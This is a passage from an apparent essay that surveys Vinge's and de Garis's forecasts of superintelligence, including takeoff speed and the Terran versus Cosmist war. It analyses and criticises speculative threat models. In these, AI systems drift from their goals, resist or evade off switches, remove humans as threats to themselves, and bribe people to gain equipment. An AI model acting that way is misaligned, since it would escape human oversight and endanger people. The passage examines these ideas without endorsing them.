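In a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) offered a more practical reason. Contrary to Joy's essay, he said, the future might need us, because machines may never overcome some of their weaknesses relative to biological life. Disasters can happen to any kind of being, he said, and humans are "the all-purpose backup". Even a selfish machine could act on this reason, without believing that any being is superior to it. But a backup population doesn't have to be large, free or happy. A few thousand people in a reserve might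 be enough, and the machines might eventually design a hardier backup.

### Making people cleverer instead

Vinge's alternative was intelligence amplification, which would start from people as they are. He thought this would probably be easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. People would keep their brains, unlike in Moravec's mind transfer, though those who took amplification far enough would become what de Garis called Cyborgs. Vinge wanted researchers to design decision programs that users could guide, treat the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, and connect computers directly to the brain. He noted that even a connection of 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims.

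He also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. For a time, such teams played better than computers alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. If the same happens in other kinds of work, amplification will keep people involved only while they still improve the results.

Vinge had hoped to show that this route was clearly safer, but admitted that he could not. An early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Evolution has also left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge credited a version of this objection to his friend Mike Gannis, who added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge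 proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and letting as many people as possible benefit. These measures might stop a small group from getting far ahead, but they would not reduce human aggression. In 2010 he still thought that sudden, extreme amplification would be dangerous.

### What would be left of a person

Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, as a person differs from a dog whose mind has been sped up. He thought most speculation about superintelligence imagined the weak version, but that the strong version was a better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

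Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Two people in conversation remain separate partly because they exchange so little information. If memories and skills could pass as easily as words, minds could copy parts of themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to suit a problem, making it hard to say where one self ended and another began.

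Immortality raises the same difficulty for one person. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would seem more like a repeating tape loop than a person. One that kept growing would eventually be so much greater than the original that Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for its former self. Even the best fate on his list, in which humans become their own successors, would therefore partly replace them.

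Vinge noticed that this happy ending looked a lot like his worst case, presumably because minds dissolve into larger ones in both. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and unchanging minds. This seems to go too far, because if a component mind suffers at its work, that is bad wherever its boundaries lie. Vinge relied on something like this when he suggested that such a life might be worse than extinction.

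### The critics of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to contribute comments to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion by email followed in September 1998. The critics objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and so should be able to understand greater minds at least in general terms. In the email discussion, Hal Finney (1998) added that even ants can predict some of what humans do. Bostrom pointed out that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well.

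Vinge gave ground, defending only the claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before, though his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He could now imagine a superhuman with a conscious part not much deeper than a person's but with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied. But in 2007 Vinge again told an audience that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The milder claim suits his own work better, since he listed possible fates for humanity, which is a kind of forecast.

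Michael Nielsen, a physicist, doubted that superintelligent machines would want to dominate us, and pointed out that humans and bacteria can both be called the Earth's dominant species. Vinge agreed that people and superhumans might coexist. He suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind with us. The novelist Gregory Benford expected the advanced minds to keep depending on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure, in which case people could not protect themselves by threatening to withhold anything. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), written after Vinge's death that March, Nielsen returned to superintelligence as one case of the recurring problem of how to benefit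 from ever more powerful technologies while supplying enough safety for civilisation to flourish.

### Hours or decades

Another of the 1998 critics, the philosopher Max More, doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world in days or weeks, because it would need money, partners and time for experiments. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, and the speed of the transition became central to his later thinking about survival. In the 2003 notes he defined a "hard takeoff" as a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" as one taking decades or even more than a century. A soft takeoff would give people time to plan, to experiment and, as he put it in April 2005, to create good feeling with the new minds.

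The hard takeoff Vinge feared most would come at the end of an arms race. Two countries would spy on each other's superintelligence projects with better and better technology until, in the final hours, both took enormous risks. In 1998 he had said that this might be "a real extinction event".

In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge gave two reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously. Malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread very quickly, and early humans changed the world far faster than other animals could. Neither is strong evidence, because the worm copied itself onto machines that already existed, and the rise of humans was fast only by the standards of evolution. So far AI has improved over years and largely in public, which looks more like a soft takeoff, though the last stage could still be quick. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban recalls Vinge saying in a 2008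 interview that a transition lasting years would let people help shape the outcome.

### If the Singularity never came

In 1993 Vinge thought a world without the Singularity would probably look like a golden age, though progress would end. Ten years later he considered software the strongest reason to expect such a world. He proposed, half-jokingly, that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware kept improving at Moravec's rate, its logarithm would rise by the same amount every year, and software would improve steadily without accelerating. In 1998 he had suggested watching whether engineers turned from conventional design to biological methods as a way to tell which future was coming. Engineers did turn to biological methods, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

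By 2007 Vinge was less hopeful about a future without the Singularity. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) described three such futures: a return to the nuclear standoff, a long golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought the wheel was much more plausible than the golden age, and that its worst collapse could kill everyone on Earth. He therefore called the Singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome", though he accepted that it might be a catastrophe too. If it did not happen, he thought humanity's best hope was self-sufficient settlements in space. Building them would also be risky, because rockets cheap enough for the job would be close to weapons of mass destruction.

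## Hugo de Garis: humans as pests, and a war over the risk

Vinge thought rivalry between countries would defeat any ban on superintelligent machines. De Garis expected people to try for a ban anyway, and to fight a world war over it. He thought these machines, which he called artilects, might exterminate humanity, and that nobody could rule this out. He also thought it almost certain that people who feared this would first go to war with the people who wanted to build artilects. That war could break out even if artilects would have turned out harmless.

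De Garis called a war between groups of humans an "artilect war" and a war between humans and artilects a "species dominance war", which the artilects would be sure to win. He told the journalist Bruno Bayley that he rejected "the Terminator scenario" of people against machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart.

De Garis first described both conflicts in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), which he wrote for a philosophy journal in May 1989. The 2001 manuscript added a detailed account of what leads to war, and the 2008 conference paper changed how the war begins.

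### Goodwill that might not last

In 1989 de Garis accepted that engineers would build clearly intelligent but obedient machines. He worried about later machines that could redesign themselves. Such an artilect would try random changes on parts of itself and keep the ones that worked, much as natural selection does. It could do this very quickly, because signals travel about a million times faster in electronics than in nerves.

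A machine that changes itself can judge whether a change to one part has worked by standards set in a higher part, but it has no such standards for its highest part. De Garis thought artilects might have to fall back on survival, biology's only standard. Their "moral circuits" could then change until they felt no sympathy for people. Engineers might install something like Asimov's laws at the start, but those laws could change along with everything else.

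An artilect could, however, judge a proposed change by the standards it already has. If it cares about people, it can foresee that a version of itself without that care might harm them, so it has a reason to preserve that care. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-improving machines would protect their goals in this way. But his argument assumes that the machine can tell what a change to its own design will do.

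De Garis doubted that it could, based on his own work building neural circuits with genetic algorithms. He usually did not try to find out how the winning circuits worked. He wrote in the 2001 manuscript that an engineer with enough patience might analyse one finished circuit, but that this would not help much in designing the next. He expected artilects, which would have vastly more parts, to be opaque to their builders and probably to themselves.

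Today's developers adjust a neural network's connections step by step instead of breeding variants, but de Garis was right that they would only partly understand what they made, so they too rely heavily on testing. Even so, the machines' attitudes need not be unpredictable. Selection can favour kindness as well as cleverness, and people bred friendly dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons. But nobody knows whether a machine that is kind in tests will stay kind once it is cleverer than its testers.

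De Garis thought the tests might be too dangerous to run on a machine at least as intelligent as a human. He also had little faith in an off switch. It might work on an isolated machine, but shutting down a network that ran the economy could leave millions of people without work or food. By 2012 he was calling the hope of permanently friendly AI "ridiculous". 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) lists his reasons, including the possibility that a cosmic ray might strike a molecular circuit and turn a friendly machine unfriendly. This reason is weak because engineers already protect computers from stray radiation with spare parts and error-correcting codes.

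### The mosquito and the carpet

De Garis's mosquito comparison is a point about uncertainty, though it sounds like a prediction when quoted alone. In the manuscript, he is replying to an imagined reader who objects that artilects would know we were their parents and treat us with respect. De Garis says that this may well happen, but that nobody could be certain of it. Artilects might be so far above us that our survival was a matter of "supreme indifference" to them. He describes someone swatting a mosquito without a thought for how marvellously intricate it is, and asks who can say that artilects would not feel the same about people. Later he allows that the chance of extermination "may be remote", and finds it plausible that artilects would ignore us and leave the planet.

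Artilects that were merely indifferent to people would not kill them unless something brought the two into conflict, just as people swat the mosquito that lands on them but ignore nearly all the others. In the 1989 paper, de Garis suggested that artilects might remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species if materials ran short on Earth. He thought the artilects' experiments on themselves might cause the shortage, because the resulting offspring could live forever and might refuse to die when an experiment failed. Every experiment could therefore add another permanent consumer.

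As another example, he told Bayley that artilects might decide oxygen was bad for their circuits and get rid of it, with no more thought for us than he gave to the bacteria he killed by walking across a carpet. The writer Sam Harris makes the same point with builders who have nothing against the ants on a site but want the land, according to Conscious Entities' *It’s not Intelligence* (2016).

De Garis also expected artilects to find Earth provincial and leave to explore a trillion trillion stars. Artilects that could leave would have little need to fight over one planet's metals, though they might use up the nearest planet before they went. Self-defence seems a more plausible motive for conflict, but de Garis mentioned it only when a reader suggested putting a bomb inside every artilect. A machine that people can destroy has a reason to get rid of the threat, even if it otherwise cares little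 about them.

The philosopher Blay Whitby thought that forecasters of robot rule had ignored motive. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (Whitby, 2000), he pointed out that the cleverest people do not run human societies, and asked why machines would make the considerable effort to dominate us. This objection weakens forecasts of machine tyranny more than it weakens de Garis's, because machines could remove the oxygen without wishing to rule anybody. De Garis did explain how intelligence could give a machine power. A clever enough machine could offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for whatever equipment it wanted, and such a bribe would be hard to refuse.

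He wrote much less about how people would live under artilects. The manuscript's chapter on the "artilect era" hardly mentions people and is mostly about what artilects might do, such as crossing the universe through wormholes or creating new universes. Artilects might also learn to build minds from the particles inside atomic nuclei. Those minds would be as far beyond artilects as artilects are beyond us, so the artilects might fight a war of their own over whether to risk building them. De Garis did expect people to live comfortably before the artilect era, while household robots were clever enough to do dull and dangerous work but not yet clever enough to frighten anyone.

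### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

Cosmists want humanity to build artilects. They think an eighty-year human life on one small planet matters very little compared with what a godlike mind could do, and that building such a mind would give scientists a religion they could believe in. The most extreme Cosmists would value a single artilect above a trillion trillion people. De Garis expected the robot industry, which he thought would be the world's largest, to help them. He also expected help from the armed forces of the United States and China, because neither country could let the other get ahead.

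The Terrans (de Garis called them "Terras" in 1989) reply that nobody has the right to gamble with the whole species. Since no one can calculate the risk, they want to make it zero by never building artilects. They would still object if the Cosmists moved to a distant planet, because the artilects could come back. De Garis admitted choosing the two names to make the Cosmists sound broad-minded and the Terrans parochial.

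The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Some of them hope this will prevent the conflict, since nobody would be left to object. De Garis thought this would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. His hardware figures implied that even a small implant would vastly outperform the brain around it, so the person would be an "artilect in human disguise". He imagined a mother who gives her newborn such an implant and finds that she has, in effect, killed her child. Cyborgs would also look like everyone else, so Terrans could not tell which of their neighbours had changed. De Garis thought the suspicion would make the Terrans strike sooner.

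De Garis put himself on both sides, writing "Publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". He wanted people to have the chance to stop the Cosmists, but he kept building brains, arguing that dangerous machines were decades away and useful ones would come first. Readers called him a hypocrite, and he took the charge seriously. His second wife's mother had died at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath" (gigadeath was his word for deaths in the billions). When asked whether he would continue if he knew that billions would die, he gave no firm answer.

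De Garis defended his Cosmist side with a story. An alien visits Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and Beethoven's Ninth will never exist. De Garis thought this would be a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", and he thought that stopping at the human level would be a tragedy of the same kind.

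The story is a good argument against stopping forever, but not against waiting a century to find out how to build artilects safely, because the alien's change is permanent and a moratorium could be temporary. Unlike humans, bacteria had no plans, fears or grandchildren they cared about. They also still exist in enormous numbers, so the story fits a future in which humans and artilects both survive at least as well as one in which artilects replace us.

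### Why the Terrans would shoot first

In the 2001 version, household robots improve every year until something goes badly wrong, such as a robot poisoning its owners or military machines escaping control. Public anger then forces governments to impose a worldwide ban. Committed Cosmists go underground and eventually set up a secret colony on an asteroid, perhaps disguised as a mining company or a religious order. There they work on artilects and a weapon to deter attack. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten each other much as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War, and sooner or later they fight. If the Terrans win, another generation of Cosmists tries again, and de Garis thought they would succeed in the end.

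Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed that de Garis's future closely resembled Moravec's, in which the ambitious minds also move into space. Moravec expected them to leave Earth alone for some time, whereas de Garis had the Terrans chase them.

By 2008 de Garis had dropped the asteroid from his scenario. He now expected a world government by about 2050, and he expected the Terrans to seize it in a coup and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Terrans would have to act before artilects existed, because no human army could defeat artilects. The Cosmists would anticipate the purge and arm themselves, so it would turn into a war. In the 2001 manuscript he had expected a global state to end major wars.

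The case for striking first depends on how many people the strike would kill. Suppose that artilects, if built, would kill all *N* people on Earth with probability *p*, and that a strike would certainly prevent this at a cost of *D* lives. Counting only people alive at the time, the strike saves lives on average if

*p* × *N* > *D*.

With ten billion people on Earth, a purge that killed ten million Cosmists would be expected to save more lives than it took if *p* were above one in a thousand. If the purge set off a war that killed five billion, *p* would have to be above one half. The Terrans plan for a purge, but de Garis predicted something like the war, so Terrans who believed his forecast would have much less reason to strike. Counting future generations strengthens the case for striking, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. De Garis did think humanity was more likely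 to survive a human war than an attack by artilects.

A government able to carry out such a purge could presumably inspect laboratories instead. De Garis feared that inspection would fail if the molecular technology he foresaw let people build an artilect in a basement. Developers train today's most capable AI in data centres that are very hard to hide, so a ban is easier to police than he expected, at least for now.

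De Garis thought people would need at least five to ten years to see the machines improving, argue, form camps and arm. If machines went from the first real signs of intelligence to explosive improvement in less time, there would be no artilect war, though the danger from the artilects themselves would remain. He expected the first interestingly intelligent machines no earlier than 2030, and they have arrived sooner. If the rest happens as quickly, artilects could come to treat humans as pests without people first fighting a war over that risk.

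### Nine billion dead, from three points

De Garis based his estimate of the war's casualties on a graph. It shows one million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and then a curve rising to billions late in this century. He gave no formula, but an exponential curve is the natural way to fill one in. If deaths rose from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, they multiplied by 75 in 130 years, doubling about every 21 years. Continuing to 2090 gives

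1 million × 75^(275/130) ≈ 9 billion,

which is nearly everyone the United Nations expects to be alive then.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. With 50 million deaths in the Second World War, the forecast falls to about 4 billion, and with 100 million it rises to 17 billion, which is more people than will be alive. Many historians estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people, and starting from 5 million lowers the forecast to 1.5 billion. The graph's smooth rise also disappears if it includes the Taiping Rebellion in China, which de Garis left out. That war killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, as many as he allowed for the First World War.

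Even a well-drawn curve of this kind would show only how deadly a great war might be, not whether one will happen. The great powers have not fought each other directly on that scale since 1945. De Garis's figure is not absurd, because a large nuclear war could probably kill billions today, but the graph adds no support for it.

### Show of hands

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but the vote was usually close to even and never far outside 60 to 40 either way. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But his audiences had chosen to attend a talk on godlike machines, had just heard an enthusiast describe them, and risked nothing by raising a hand. De Garis himself did not rely on the votes when he imagined the crisis, in which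 he expected fear to turn most people into Terrans.

Surveys of the general public are closer to his original guess. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of American adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever, and 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on the issue, but the Pew Research Center, which doesn't, found the same year that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. Neither organisation asked de Garis's question, and people who want proof of safety first are not quite Terrans, who think such proof is impossible.

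Most AI specialists who responded to him in 2000 were unimpressed. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) called the idea of a machine takeover "silly" and was surprised that educated people believed it. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, was an exception. According to a news report reposted online as *ROBOT: Swiss Hysteria*, he agreed with de Garis that thinking robots could be dangerous, though he expected the robots themselves to conquer humanity. Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reports that Britain's largest society of AI researchers publicly objected when the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas lectures. Whitby was kinder, congratulating Warwick, de Garis and Moravec on starting a public debate and asking for "a little more reason" in it.

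Moss (2000), in *Re: Hugo de Garis*, quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technology, as saying that de Garis might be worsening the problem by setting up the conflict in advance "in a very cartoonish manner". This criticism seems fair, because people told that they must be either Terrans or Cosmists, and that the other side is planning to kill them, have a reason to arm. De Garis felt he had a duty to warn the public while there was still time. He promised a worried reader only that he would "perhaps" tone down his warnings if opinion turned too hostile.

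Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that forecasts like these repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfected one. De Garis had called Cosmism a religion himself, so the comparison would hardly have bothered him, and a forecast that follows this pattern can still be true. But the pattern does help explain why he divided humanity into two camps and had such trouble imagining a compromise.

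His dismissal of safety research has the same problem. In 2012 he argued that work on friendly AI was pointless because Terran politicians would never allow artilects. But he also believed that the Cosmists would eventually build them in secret, in which case people would badly need the research.

De Garis thought the public argument would be well under way by 2010. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) reports that he later expected a Hollywood film to make it mainstream by 2014. The argument became mainstream about a decade after that, once millions of people had used chatbots, which is closer to the mechanism in his manuscript than to the film. As he predicted, it cuts across the division between left and right. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence attracted both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former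 national security adviser. But much of the political fight is about regulation, jobs and data centres, and spending is the main tactic. In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched a fund of more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

Avowed Cosmists are also rare. Richard Sutton comes close, but the leading companies say they are building AI for people's benefit. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they have continued to build it. De Garis had no separate category for people who fear the machines and build them anyway, although he was one himself. He defined a Cosmist as anyone in favour of building artilects, whatever the reason, so these people count as Cosmists. A Terran who used that definition would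 regard many people as enemies even though they consider themselves to be on humanity's side.
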